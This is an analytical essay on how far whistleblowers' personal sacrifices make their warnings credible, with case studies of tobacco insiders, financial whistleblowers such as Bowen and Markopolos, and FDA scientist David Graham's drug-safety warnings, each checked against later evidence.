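Protecting insiders makes each warning less convincing, but it also brings out true warnings that nobody would otherwise hear. Lawmakers can resolve this dilemma by having more warnings checked.

In the earlier battery example, 100 of 1,000 new designs are dangerous, and each design has one engineer who knows it well. If engineers lose their jobs for speaking up, about 27 give a warning, and eight of them are right. If they face no penalty, 315 give a warning, and 45 are right. A listener who can only go by the warnings will find those that lead to job loss twice as credible, at 29 percent against 14. But a listener who can check every warning could find 45 dangerous designs when there is no penalty, rather than eight.

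Suppose a regulator tests every battery design that draws a warning, using a test that catches 90 percent of dangerous designs and wrongly fails 5 percent of sound ones. If warning requires a personal sacrifice, the regulator finds seven dangerous designs, and 88 percent of the designs that fail the test are dangerous. If warning requires no sacrifice, the regulator finds 40, and 75 percent of those that fail are dangerous. Testing removes most of the difference in credibility between the two kinds of warning, and the warnings made without sacrifice protect the public from 33 additional dangerous designs.

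But the regulator has had to run 315 tests instead of 27. If it could run only 50 and chose at random among the warnings from protected engineers, it would find about six dangerous designs, one fewer than if engineers lost their jobs for speaking. Protecting engineers without the money to investigate their warnings would then be slightly worse than not protecting them, which is roughly what happened to the prosecutors in Hamburg.

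Investigating tips also affects who speaks up. Employees keep quiet partly because they doubt that regulators will look into what they say, according to Heese and Leonelli (2025) in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*. A regulator known for following up tips may receive more of them even if employees risk just as much by speaking.

A test can also let a listener be right more often than the engineer's own judgement would allow, since a laboratory that burns the cell again doesn't rely on that judgement. Her forecast about people's homes is harder to check in advance, and for a claim like that her willingness to make a personal sacrifice may remain some of the only evidence a listener has.

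## What did the tobacco insiders lose, and which of their claims were confirmed?

Lawsuits eventually forced American cigarette makers to publish millions of pages of their own files, which gives the public a rare chance to check insiders' claims about a company. Three insiders' stories are worth comparing with those files because they gave up very different things. Jeffrey Wigand was a dismissed research chief, Victor DeNoble was a psychologist whose employer had closed his laboratory, and Merrell Williams was a paralegal who copied secret papers.

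The most thorough check of the insiders' claims came from a civil racketeering case that the American government brought against the major manufacturers in 1999. Judge Gladys Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, concluded that the manufacturers had schemed to defraud smokers "in most, but not all, of the areas alleged". She had heard nine months of evidence and made more than 4,000 findings of fact, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2016). An appeals court upheld the manufacturers' liability in 2009.

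Her ruling is only partly independent confirmation of the insiders' claims, since Wigand and DeNoble both testified for the government at the trial. The companies' internal papers are better evidence, because the people who wrote them had no wish to help a whistleblower.

### What Wigand lost

Brown & Williamson, then America's third-largest tobacco company, paid Wigand $300,000 a year. When the public first heard of him, he was teaching at a Louisville high school for about $30,000. The company had fired him in March 1993, before he went to any regulator or reporter. Wigand blamed the dismissal on his complaints about safety. Even if he was right, he had not given up the salary to warn the public, and losing it gave him a reason to want revenge. His loss of income is therefore poor evidence that he believed what he later said on television.

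The risks he took afterwards are much better evidence. Later in 1993 the company sued him for breaking a confidentiality agreement and cut off his severance pay and health insurance. He "reluctantly settled", according to PBS, and signed a new lifelong agreement. He now knew what the company did to people who talked, and in 1994 he began secretly helping the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In August 1995 he recorded an interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. The company sued him again that November. A few days later he gave sworn evidence in Mississippi, although a Kentucky court had ordered him to keep quiet and he risked jail when he got home. He also reported anonymous threats against his family, and his marriage broke up.

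He also had some gains. CBS had paid him $12,000 to advise on an earlier story and had promised to cover his costs if anyone sued him for libel. A Hollywood film and work as a lecturer, expert witness and consultant came later, but he could hardly have counted on those in 1995. If he had only wanted revenge, he could have found a safer way to get it.

The company tried to show that Wigand was a liar. Two private detectives visited the home of a former colleague to ask for help with a "personality sketch", as Time's *Tobacco Blues* reported, and the investigation grew into a 500-page dossier. One of the company's lawyers said that Wigand's life appeared to be "a pattern of lies", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says*. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal then checked the main allegations against him and found scant or contradictory evidence for many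 of them. Some were untrue, such as the charge that he had pleaded guilty to shoplifting.

The journalist Marie Brenner, who was writing a profile of Wigand at the time, told Vanity Fair that the campaign emphasized "who Wigand was rather than what he knew". A proven habit of lying would have been a fair reason to doubt his account of private conversations, but nothing in the dossier could have shown what the company did with its tobacco.

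### Wigand's claims, one by one

Wigand said that Brown & Williamson was in the business of delivering nicotine and used ammonia to increase its effect. A 54-page company handbook from 1991 supports him. It taught leaf blenders and product developers that ammonia frees nicotine from the leaf and turns it into a form that affects smokers more strongly. Kessler also found that the manufacturers had falsely denied controlling nicotine levels "in order to create and sustain addiction", according to a heading quoted in Clear The Air's *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris*. The corrective statements that companies had to publish after the case list ammonia among their methods of controlling nicotine, but give its purpose as making the smoke taste less harsh. The evidence that companies used ammonia is stronger than the evidence for the size of its effect, because scientists have since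 disagreed about how much extra nicotine smokers absorb as a result.

Wigand's most famous accusation was against Thomas Sandefur, the company's chief executive, who had told Congress in 1994, "I believe that nicotine is not addictive." In the broadcast reprinted in the Congressional Record (1996), Wigand said, "I believe he perjured himself." This accusation combines two claims. The first is that the company knew nicotine was addictive, and the papers leave little doubt of that. Addison Yeaman, its general counsel, wrote in a 1963 memo that nicotine is addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it.

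The second claim, that Sandefur did not believe his own testimony, is much harder to prove, partly because people disagreed about what "addictive" meant. Many in the industry kept to an older definition that required intoxication or severe withdrawal. The Justice Department investigated the executives for perjury but never charged them. The thirty-year-old memo does not settle the matter either, since Sandefur may not have read it. *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (Brenner, 1996) reports that Wigand learned of the company's 1960s studies only after he had left. If the head of research did not know about them, the chief executive might not have known either. Wigand said that Sandefur had contradicted the testimony when they talked privately about nicotine, but the evidence for this is mostly Wigand's own account.

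The evidence is weakest on coumarin, a sweet-smelling flavouring. Wigand said that he had wanted it out of a pipe tobacco because it caused tumours in rodents, and that Sandefur refused because removing it would hurt sales. He had good grounds for concern. American regulators had banned coumarin from food in 1954 because it damaged animals' livers, and a government study in the early 1990s did find tumours in rats and mice. But the International Agency for Research on Cancer later judged the evidence too weak to say whether coumarin causes cancer in people. Kessler's case adds little because it concerned cigarettes. Wigand may have reported the conversation accurately and been right to want the flavouring removed, but still have overestimated the danger to smokers.

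He also said that the company's lawyers had repeatedly concealed damaging research, and there is strong confirmation of this. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), published in the American Medical Association's journal, used internal papers to trace how lawyers helped select scientific projects. Kessler's ruling also has sections on research that executives and lawyers directed together.

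His claims therefore follow the same pattern as the battery engineer's in the first section. Those about what the company did and wrote down were better confirmed than those about what another man believed and how dangerous a chemical was.

### DeNoble, Mele and the rats

Philip Morris hired Victor DeNoble in 1980 to help find a substitute for nicotine that would have the same effect on the brain without harming the heart. *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D* describes the experiments he ran there with Paul Mele and a few others.

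In the main experiment, rats could press a lever that did nothing or one that sent nicotine into a vein. If a rat kept pressing the nicotine lever more often, nicotine was a "reinforcer", meaning that the animal would work to get it. Earlier researchers had used food to encourage their rats, which made it hard to tell whether the animals were working for the food or the nicotine. DeNoble's group did without food by giving each dose over three or four seconds instead of eleven to thirteen.

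The rats did work for nicotine, though less hard than rats work for cocaine. The researchers then gave some of them mecamylamine, which blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, and these rats stopped taking nicotine. Others received hexamethonium, which blocks nicotine's effects only in the rest of the body, and they kept taking it, so the reward came from nicotine's effects in the brain.

DeNoble testified that he had not designed the experiment to test whether nicotine is addictive, and that self-administration is one sign of an addictive drug but not enough by itself. He also said that rats used to nicotine did not change their behaviour when he took it away. This result suited the company, and the study was the only one his managers encouraged him to publish.

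The journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted the paper on the levers in 1983, but his managers made him withdraw it. On April 5, 1984, they closed the laboratory and told him to kill the animals. He remembers being told that this was because the work conflicted with the industry's position in litigation.

DeNoble's losses were modest compared with Wigand's. Philip Morris offered him a much lesser job, a cash settlement if he left at once, or continued pay while he looked for work. He took the pay and had a job offer within a week or two. He and Mele took their main risk in 1986, when they presented some of the research at conferences and sent two papers to the journal without permission. Philip Morris threatened action, and DeNoble withdrew the paper on the levers for a second time. It has never appeared in a journal.

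By the time the two men testified to Congress in April 1994, most of the risk was gone. A congressman had already released the unpublished study, and Philip Morris had agreed to free them from their secrecy agreements. The testimony led to a new career for DeNoble as a speaker, and he later spoke to 300,000 to 400,000 schoolchildren a year. Someone who judged him by what he sacrificed to testify would have had little reason to believe him.

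Yet DeNoble's claims have held up at least as well as Wigand's. His annual reports describe the experiments, and the two threatening letters he received from the company's lawyer survive. Kessler's ruling lists a similar letter to Mele among the racketeering acts. DeNoble described one finding as less dramatic than the company's own record shows. He remembered that a colleague had used the nicotine and acetaldehyde (another reinforcing chemical in smoke) in different brands to predict cigarette sales with more than 80 percent accuracy, while notes from the 1982 meeting put the accuracy at 96 percent. He also said that he did not know whether Philip Morris had ever used the research in a cigarette.

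In 1994 Philip Morris said that its research had not found nicotine addictive and that it had not suppressed the results (Los Angeles Times, 1994). DeNoble's own account of what the experiment could prove gives the first statement some support, but the withdrawn paper and the letters contradict the second. In October 1999 the company publicly accepted that smoking is addictive.

### The paralegal's papers

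Merrell Williams indexed Brown & Williamson's confidential documents for a Louisville law firm that represented the company, and he secretly copied thousands of pages. He had heart trouble, which he blamed on smoking, and he believed the papers proved the company had hidden the danger. He later sought compensation for his illness, so his motives were partly personal.

In 1994 Williams gave the papers to Richard Scruggs, a lawyer working on Mississippi's lawsuit against the industry. Scruggs bought him a house and a 30-foot sailboat and paid him $3,000 a month for more than a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merrell Williams Jr. dies at 72; former paralegal fought Big Tobacco* (2013). Brown & Williamson alleged that anti-tobacco lawyers had bought the documents. Williams called the money a loan, the Press Herald reported. With the house, the boat and the payments, he may well have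 gained more money than he lost. He did lose his marriage and his health, according to a 1995 article summarised by IRE, an organisation of investigative journalists.

None of this changes what Yeaman wrote in his 1963 memo. If Williams had only told reporters that a company lawyer once called nicotine addictive, the sailboat would have been a good reason to doubt him. With the memo in hand, anyone judging the claim needed to know only whether the memo was genuine. Brown & Williamson helped show that it was by going to court to recover the documents as stolen property, since a company would have little reason to demand the return of forgeries.

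Williams could still have misled people through his choice of pages, but other sources reduced that worry. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), the introduction to a series of medical papers on the documents, also drew on files from Congress and from a former officer of British American Tobacco, the parent company. Stanton Glantz, a researcher who had received 4,000 pages from an anonymous sender, told PBS that Philip Morris papers obtained separately by Congress were "completely consistent" with them. Later lawsuits forced the release of millions of pages, which make it very hard to argue that Williams had picked a few unrepresentative memos.

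In 1999, a Mississippi judge in a family's lawsuit against the industry barred it from calling the documents stolen and preferred the phrase "taken with or without authorization", The Clarion-Ledger (1999) reported. The lawyers expected to show the jurors the papers without calling Williams as a witness.

### What Wigand's sacrifice added

Most of the public heard of Wigand after Williams's documents had come out, though many people remember him as the man who revealed the industry's secrets. Newspapers were printing the documents by May 1994, and the medical papers appeared in July 1995. CBS did not broadcast Wigand's full interview until February 1996.

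His word mattered more in private, before outsiders had much to compare it with. A campaigner he telephoned in September 1993 was willing to help but suspected he was an industry spy. An official who listened to him in early 1994 would have had the same worry.

Suppose that this official thought it equally likely that the company did or did not manipulate nicotine. If Wigand had risked nothing, his word might have had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, as the anonymous warnings did in the earlier example, and it would have raised the probability to 60 percent. With a ratio of 3.7, as for the costly warnings, it would have raised it to 79 percent. Now suppose that the official had already read company papers with a ratio of 100. They would put the probability at 99 percent before Wigand said anything. His word would then raise it to 99.3 percent if he had risked nothing and 99.7 percent if he had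 risked a great deal. The same sacrifice is worth 19 percentage points in the first case and less than half a point in the second. (The ratios are invented, and the calculation treats his word and the papers as independent.)

Wigand was still useful after the papers came out because he could explain them. PBS credits him with bringing industry documents "to life" and calls his deposition the most important evidence to come from inside the industry. A lawyer who has a blending recipe may still need a chemist to explain why it calls for ammonia. For that work, Wigand's expertise mattered more than his sacrifice. His sacrifice still matters as evidence for his account of his private conversations with Sandefur, which the papers support only indirectly.

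## What do warnings about finance show about motive and accuracy?

Warnings about finance help test how much a speaker's motives matter, because the claims are mostly about money and eventually get checked. Three well-known whistleblowers had very different stakes. Richard Bowen lost his position at Citigroup. Harry Markopolos earned nothing by warning about Bernard Madoff, but later took a share of a hedge fund's profits for warning about General Electric. Eric Ben-Artzi turned down $8.25 million after helping to expose Deutsche Bank.

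### Bowen's count of bad mortgages

Each year Citigroup bought about $50 billion of mortgages from more than 1,600 smaller lenders without first checking the files. It resold most of them, mainly to the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and promised the buyers that the loans met its own standards. If a loan didn't, the buyer could make Citigroup buy it back. Bowen's underwriters, who judge whether a loan meets the rules, examined a small sample after each purchase.

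Reports to a committee at the bank showed that 95 percent of the sampled loans passed. In *Testimony of Richard M. Bowen, III* (2010), Bowen told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the panel that Congress set up to explain the crash, that he found in mid-2006 that only 40 percent had passed. The other 55 percent would have passed if documents missing from the file, such as proof of the borrower's income, had turned up and confirmed what the lender said. With the 5 percent that failed outright, 60 percent were defective. In 2007 the defect rate rose above 80 percent.

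Managers told Bowen that a missing document was a technicality and that the affected loans would perform as well as the others. Bowen suspected that lenders were leaving out documents that would have led to a rejection. In November 2007 new software let the bank compare the groups. Of the loans that passed, 5.7 percent were at least 30 days behind on payments, against 9.4 percent of those with missing documents and 13.4 percent of those that failed. Bowen was right that the loans with missing documents would perform worse, although more than 90 percent of them were not that far behind at that point. A loan counted as "defective" if a buyer could send it back, whether or not the borrower would default.

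His evidence on government-insured mortgages was weaker. His staff found defects in 70 percent of a sample drawn only from borrowers with credit scores below 550, who are among the riskiest. He concluded that 70 percent of the unsampled loans were defective too, but this sample can't be assumed to represent the rest.

On November 3, 2007, Bowen emailed Robert Rubin, a former Treasury secretary who chaired the bank's executive committee, and three other senior managers. He warned of "significant but possibly unrecognized financial losses" and asked for an investigation by people outside his division. A company lawyer called three days later and more or less told him to wait for another call, which came in January. By February the bank had reassigned the last of his underwriting duties, which had once included managing 220 staff, and put him on paid leave. He left in January 2009 after signing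 a confidentiality agreement.

Bowen had good reason to expect this. In 1984 an Oklahoma bank dismissed him after he pressed for tighter controls, and regulators closed the bank two years later. His loss at Citigroup was therefore close to voluntary, which makes it good evidence of sincerity. He also had something to gain from putting his warnings in writing, since a manager responsible for loan quality might want proof that he had objected. He later built a career as a speaker, which SpeakInc's *Richard Bowen Profile* advertises. But neither motive could have changed how many files lacked proof of income.

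### What the inquiry and the settlements confirmed

The commission's final report retold Bowen's account in 2011. Citigroup told the commission that it had investigated his claims and revised its underwriting reviews. According to Americans Who Tell the Truth, a portrait project that honours him, the commission's staff made him cut parts of his written testimony.

The clearest official confirmation came from a suit by Sherry Hunt, who had worked under Bowen. In 2012 Citigroup's mortgage arm paid $158.3 million to settle her False Claims Act suit and admitted that it had certified unqualified loans for government insurance. Hunt received about $31 million. In 2013 the bank agreed to pay Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac about $1.4 billion in total over loans they had bought. These payments support Bowen's warning that the bank's promises to buyers would be expensive, though they cover other years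 as well as his.

The day after Bowen's email, Citigroup announced that it expected to lose $8 billion to $11 billion on mortgage securities. Those securities belonged to its investment bank, not his division, so Citigroup's near-collapse shouldn't count as further proof that his warning was accurate. A listener who remembers only that Bowen warned and Citigroup needed a bailout will credit him with a forecast he didn't make.

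### The arithmetic against Madoff

Markopolos never worked for Madoff. His employer, a Boston investment firm, asked him to study Madoff as a competitor, and he could not reproduce Madoff's results, according to Boston College's *Googled*. He first took his suspicions to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2000 and tried again in 2001. In November 2005 he sent a memo listing 29 red flags. In April 2008 he emailed the case to another SEC official under the heading *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York*, explaining that he had already submitted it three times in Boston and that Boston had forwarded it to New York each time. Madoff confessed that December, when he ran out of money.

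Madoff claimed to use a strategy called a split-strike conversion. He said he bought shares in large companies, bought put options to limit his losses if the market fell, and paid for them by selling call options, which capped his gains if it rose a lot. A fund using this strategy would still lose money when the market fell, but its losses would be capped. Suppose a fund holds $100 of shares, its puts take effect at $95 and its calls at $105, and it sells the calls for as much as it pays for the puts. If the market falls 20 percent, the fund loses only $5. If the market falls 3 percent, the fund loses $3, because the puts don't help until the shares are worth less than $95.

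A large fund that invested with Madoff had reported losses in only seven of 174 months. If an honest version of the strategy lost money in just one month in five, it would have had about 35 losing months. The chance of seven or fewer would be about one in a billion, assuming monthly results are independent.

Another red flag was the limited supply of options. Madoff said he used the S&P 100 index. One contract on it covers 100 times the index's value, which was about 560 in late 2005, so each contract protected about $56,000 of shares. Markopolos estimated that Madoff managed $20 billion to $30 billion. Protecting that much would have taken roughly 360,000 to 540,000 put contracts, more than all the contracts of this kind then open on the exchange. Madoff could have bought options privately from banks, but the banks would have needed to offset their own risk, much of it in the same market.

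These calculations ruled out the strategy but did not prove that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays old investors with new investors' money. He might have been earning real profits illegally by trading ahead of his brokerage customers. Markopolos considered both possibilities in his memo. At the time, the SEC could pay bounties for reporting insider trading, which would cover the illegal trading, but not for reporting a Ponzi scheme. Even so, he called the Ponzi scheme much more likely and said he was reporting it because "it's the right thing to do", in a passage that Skinner (2008) reprinted.

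*SEC incompetence and secrecy over Madoff enrages Congress* reports that he gave up several hundred hours to the work, but he lost no job over it, and a rival's downfall might have helped his employer. A listener who judged him by his sacrifice would have seen a competitor with a grudge who perhaps hoped for a bounty. His calculations were good regardless of his motives. Knab describes a partner at a Geneva investment firm who also reached the right conclusion by piecing together information from outside.

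### The same man on General Electric

On August 15, 2019, Markopolos published a report of about 170 pages calling General Electric (GE) "a bigger fraud than Enron", the energy company that collapsed in 2001. According to Fortune (2019), he said that GE's insurance business needed another $18.5 billion in cash immediately and faced a further $10.5 billion charge under a new accounting rule, and that GE was hiding a loss of more than $9 billion on Baker Hughes, an oilfield services company. He also predicted that GE would file for bankruptcy (UPI, 2019).

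This time Markopolos had shown his findings in advance to a hedge fund, which bet against GE's shares and promised him part of its profits. The fund would have done this by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and hoping to buy them back for less. GE's shares fell 11 percent on the day the report came out. A fund that had sold $100 million of them short could have made up to about $11 million, even if the report was entirely false. Markopolos had also applied for an official whistleblower award, which he could collect only if the authorities confirmed his claims. The hedge fund's money came sooner and depended only on other investors believing him.

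He disclosed the arrangement, which counts in his favour. He also risked a reputation he had spent years earning, since someone who exposes frauds for a living will find fewer partners after a false alarm. Still, he probably stood to gain overall whether he was right or wrong, so the risk he took gave listeners no reason to think him sincere.

Two months later, Tully (2019) examined Markopolos's claims about insurance in *How the Man Who Nailed Madoff Got GE Wrong* and found GE's account more accurate. Markopolos had written that the new rule would force GE to raise the insurance reserves in its published accounts to the higher level that state regulators require. Every accounting expert Tully interviewed said the rule did not require this. GE's head of investor communications responded to the Baker Hughes claim in *Follow Up From Last Week's Note* (2019), writing that GE had already told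 investors to expect a loss of about $7.4 billion.

Later events, including those reported in GE's *Form 8-K* (2023) and GE Aerospace's *2025 Form 10-K* (2026), allow a fuller assessment of accuracy. GE Aerospace kept the insurance business when GE split up.

| What Markopolos said in 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The insurance business needs $18.5 billion in cash at once | GE stayed solvent without it, and the business made a profit each year from 2023 to 2025 |
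| A new rule will cause a $10.5 billion charge | The rule cut shareholders' equity by $7.3 billion as of January 2021, and by $2.7 billion as of the end of 2022 |
| GE is hiding a loss of over $9 billion on Baker Hughes | GE had disclosed an expected loss of $7.4 billion and soon recorded one of about $8.7 billion |
| GE will probably go bankrupt | GE split into three companies with investment-grade credit ratings |

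Markopolos did better on the sizes of the losses than on the accusation of fraud. The effect of the new rule in January 2021 was almost exactly halfway between his $10.5 billion and Tully's estimate of $4.1 billion. But it arose because the rule made GE value its future claims using lower interest rates, not for the reason he gave, and most of it disappeared when rates rose. His Baker Hughes figure was also close, but GE had described that loss in its public filings, so it wasn't hidden.

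The best evidence in his favour is a December 2020 settlement in which GE paid $200 million. According to the SEC's *General Electric Agrees to Pay $200 Million Penalty for Disclosure Violations* (2020), GE lowered its estimates of future insurance claims from 2015 to 2017 while the cost of claims was rising, and did not tell investors how uncertain the lower estimates were. The SEC also found that GE had failed to explain that nearly half of its power division's profits in the first nine months of 2017 came from cutting its estimates of future costs. GE neither admitted nor denied the findings.

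So Markopolos was right to distrust what GE had said about its insurance. However, POWER reported that the SEC had opened its investigation in January 2018, well before his report. That same month, GE announced that it would put about $15 billion into the insurance business, so investors knew about the shortfall that the earlier estimates had concealed. Markopolos claimed that a second, larger shortfall remained. The SEC did not find one, and its order did not require GE to correct its past accounts.

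The hedge fund's money may not explain the difference between Markopolos's two warnings, because the subject had changed as well as the pay. He had traded billions of dollars of options and knew Madoff's supposed strategy from experience. GE's reserves depended on how long 342,000 elderly policyholders would live, how many would need nursing homes and how interest rates would move over decades. Nobody can settle those questions by counting contracts. An unpaid Markopolos might have misread the accounting rule in the same way, and listeners who trusted him because of Madoff were assuming that skill with options carries over to insurance.

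### The award that Ben-Artzi refused

Ben-Artzi was a risk officer at Deutsche Bank. During the financial crisis, the bank held $98 billion of insurance against companies defaulting on their debts, but the sellers of that insurance had put up only about 9 percent as collateral. If losses exceeded the collateral, the sellers could walk away rather than pay more. The bank at first reduced the portfolio's value to account for this risk, then changed its method repeatedly until it made no reduction at all.

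Ben-Artzi and two other employees reported the overvaluation, and the bank dismissed him in 2011. In 2015 it paid the SEC $55 million to settle the charges. The SEC used the bank's internal estimates to put the overvaluation at $1.5 billion or more, while others put it as high as $12 billion, according to ProMarket. The wide range is understandable, because few people trade such contracts and their value depends on a model. But the bank could not defend valuing the risk at zero when its own estimates at the time were in the billions.

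In August 2016 Ben-Artzi announced he would not take his half of a $16.5 million award. According to DW's *Deutsche Bank whistleblower spurns reward* (2016), he said he needed the money but would not "join the looting of the very people I was hired to protect". He meant the shareholders, who had paid the fine while the executives kept their bonuses.

This was by far the largest sum that any of the three knowingly gave up, but refusing it added almost no evidence that the bank had overvalued its portfolio. The SEC had settled its case over the valuation 15 months earlier, after investigating for about five years. The refusal does make it less likely that he had reported the bank for money. That would have been useful to know in 2011, when there was less evidence for his claims, but nobody could have known it then.

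The refusal is better evidence about his other claim, that the executives should have paid the fine. Few people would give up $8.25 million to support a view they did not hold, even if it brought them the worldwide press attention he received. But his sincerity doesn't show whether it is fairer for shareholders or executives to pay a fine. The Whistleblowers Blog argued that he should have taken the money and used some of it to campaign for better laws. Euromoney's *Sideways* reported that more than a month after his announcement, no large investor, director or regulator had come forward to discuss his proposal.

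### Why sound calculations went unheeded

Of the four warnings, the only one that was mostly wrong came from a man who would be paid whether or not he was right. That fits the research on awards and false claims, which suggests that payment does less harm when it depends on proof. But four warnings can't establish a rule, and these four are famous partly because three of them came true. Expertise could explain the pattern equally well, since each accurate warning concerned the speaker's own speciality. The warnings do show that someone with mixed motives can be right, as Markopolos was when he studied a rival.

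Bowen's warning required the least mathematics, since anyone at Citigroup could have pulled a hundred files and counted those without proof of income. Two managers from the bank's control unit investigated at his request in 2006 and confirmed that the division was breaking its own rules. By his account, nobody passed their findings to the internal auditors. The control unit also told Hunt to lower the priority she had given the problem in the bank's risk-tracking system, where the auditors reviewed every top-priority risk. The bank was praising its staff at the time for rising from thirteenth to third in the mortgage market. Stricter checks would have slowed that growth, so Bowen's managers had little reason to act on the figures they had.

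The SEC had no such profits to protect in Madoff's case. Markopolos told Congress that its lawyers did not understand options, and that only one of its 3,500 employees could have explained a split-strike conversion. In 2009 the agency's inspector general found that staff in New York had also discounted the complaint partly because Markopolos was neither an employee of Madoff's nor an investor with him, and they had heard that he was a competitor looking for a bounty. Instead of judging Markopolos, they could have asked the clearing house that keeps records of share ownership whether Madoff held the billions of dollars of stock he claimed, which required no understanding of options.

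## How did costly warnings about medicines hold up as the evidence came in?

Researchers often keep testing a medicine after an insider has warned about it, so the warning can be compared with later results. David Graham left the fullest record. He had worked on drug safety at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for 20 years when he told a Senate committee in November 2004 that the painkiller Vioxx had been a disaster and named five other drugs that worried him. Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist in Toronto, warned about one drug, which scientists still disagree about. Dinesh Thakur reported that his employer, a drug manufacturer, had falsified its records.

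### Graham's estimate for Vioxx

Graham became concerned in 2000, when a trial by Merck, the maker of Vioxx, found five times as many heart attacks among people taking a high dose of the drug as among people taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck said the difference arose because naproxen protects the heart. At least 80 percent of Vioxx use was at lower doses, and Graham knew of nobody studying those, so he analysed the records of almost 1.4 million patients of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health provider.

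In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham (2004) reported that the risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death was 3.7 times as high for people on high doses of Vioxx as for people on its main competitor, Celebrex, and 1.5 times as high for those on low doses. From these results he estimated that Vioxx had caused nearly 28,000 extra cases in the United States. He called that figure extremely conservative and preferred a range of 88,000 to 139,000, based on Merck's own trials.

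The number of extra heart attacks is the number of users, times their heart attack rate without the drug, times the relative risk minus one. If a million users would have had 10,000 heart attacks without the drug, a relative risk of 1.5 adds 5,000 and a relative risk of 2 adds 10,000.

Merck's trials gave relative risks of about 2 for the ordinary dose and 5 for the high one. Using those instead of 1.5 and 3.7 would at most double the estimate, from 28,000 to 56,000. The rest of the gap must come from other inputs, such as how common heart attacks already were among users. Graham says in the Senate Finance Committee's hearing transcript, *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), that he doesn't know the exact number, but that "it is closer to 100,000 than it is to 10,000". The Pink Sheet's *FDA/Kaiser Study Revises Cardiovascular Risk For Merck's Vioxx* reported that his team later corrected which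 patients it had included, giving a relative risk for Vioxx of 1.34 compared with people who had used such painkillers only in the past.

The evidence that Vioxx caused heart attacks is much stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of how many it caused. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004, seven weeks before Graham testified, because a placebo-controlled trial had found more heart attacks and strokes at the ordinary dose. The FDA had doubted that the danger extended to that dose. Sandra Kweder, who spoke for the agency at the hearing, said that earlier trials in Alzheimer's and arthritis patients had not suggested that it did.

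### What Graham risked

In August 2004, Graham prepared a conference poster advising against high doses of Vioxx. He testified that managers pressed him to change his conclusions and threatened to stop him presenting them. He softened the wording after phoning four colleagues to check that it still conveyed his message. At a meeting eight days before Merck withdrew the drug, a senior manager called his study "a scientific rumor". The FDA had nonetheless paid for the study and for his trip to the conference in France.

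Graham feared that he would be fired and consulted a group that helps whistleblowers, according to California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job*. He knowingly risked his job, though he kept it. When the committee's chairman asked him about a rumour that he planned to make his fortune as an expert witness, Graham replied that he could have done so years earlier, over the weight-loss drugs known as Fen-Phen.

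### Five more drugs

Graham told the senators that at least five drugs on the market needed a serious look "to see whether or not they belong there". A senator asked him to name them, and then to say what the FDA should do about each. He warned that he had not fully evaluated them all. Fox News reported him as saying that the sale of all five should be limited or stopped, which overstated his testimony, because he had asked for more research on Bextra and Crestor.

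| Drug | What Graham said in 2004 | Later evidence | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bextra, for arthritis pain | Needs good studies of heart risk | In a trial after heart surgery, 2.0% of patients given Bextra and a related injection had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, against 0.5% on placebo | Withdrawn in 2005, partly because of severe skin reactions |
| Meridia, for weight loss | Benefits probably don't justify the risks of raised blood pressure and stroke | In a trial of 9,804 people, most with heart disease, 11.4% on Meridia had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, against 10.0% on placebo | Withdrawn in 2010 |
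| Crestor, for cholesterol | Causes kidney failure and more severe muscle injury than similar drugs; needs intense study | A trial of 17,802 people found 44% fewer major heart problems and strokes, and no clear rise in kidney or muscle disease; a 2022 study of patient records found slightly more kidney failure than with a rival drug | Still sold; the FDA refused a petition to ban it in 2005 |
| Accutane, for acne | Causes birth defects; needs restricted distribution at once | Nobody disputed the birth defects; among Kaiser patients in California, pregnancies fell only from 3.1 to 2.7 per 1,000 courses of treatment after the FDA restricted the drug | Restricted from 2006; Roche dropped the brand in 2009, but other companies sell the drug |
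| Serevent, for asthma | Increases deaths from asthma | In a trial of 26,355 people, 13 on Serevent died of asthma, against 3 on placebo; trials in over 41,000 people found no significant increase in serious events when patients took this type of drug with an inhaled steroid | Still sold with a prominent warning; asthma patients must also take a steroid |

Graham was clearly right about Bextra and Meridia. He was also right about Serevent when patients take it alone, though the trial had already stopped and the label already carried a warning. For Accutane he recommended a policy, which the FDA adopted but which seems to have prevented few pregnancies. He was mostly wrong about Crestor, which became one of the world's best-selling drugs.

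He later warned about the diabetes drug Avandia, telling the FDA's advisers in 2007 that it should come off the market. Three years later, he and his colleagues published a study of 227,571 elderly patients. Those on Avandia had a 27 percent higher risk of stroke, a 25 percent higher risk of heart failure and a 14 percent higher risk of death than those on a similar drug, Actos. Their risk of heart attack, which had caused most of the public alarm, was 6 percent higher, a difference that could have been due to chance.

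In September 2010 the FDA limited Avandia to patients who could not control their diabetes with other drugs, and European regulators suspended it. Researchers at Duke University then re-examined a large company trial and found no clear increase in heart attacks. The FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013 and the rest in 2015. In a 2020 BMJ paper, Joshua Wallach and colleagues analysed data on individual patients from many trials and found a higher risk of heart failure but weaker evidence on heart attacks. Someone who judged Graham by regulators' actions would have thought he was right about Avandia in 2011 and wrong in 2015.

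### One expert's accuracy

Two of the five drugs that Graham named in 2004 left the market for safety reasons, far more than expected from five drugs picked at random. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 and found that companies had withdrawn three for safety reasons by 2017. At that rate, the chance of at least two withdrawals among five random drugs is less than one in 500.

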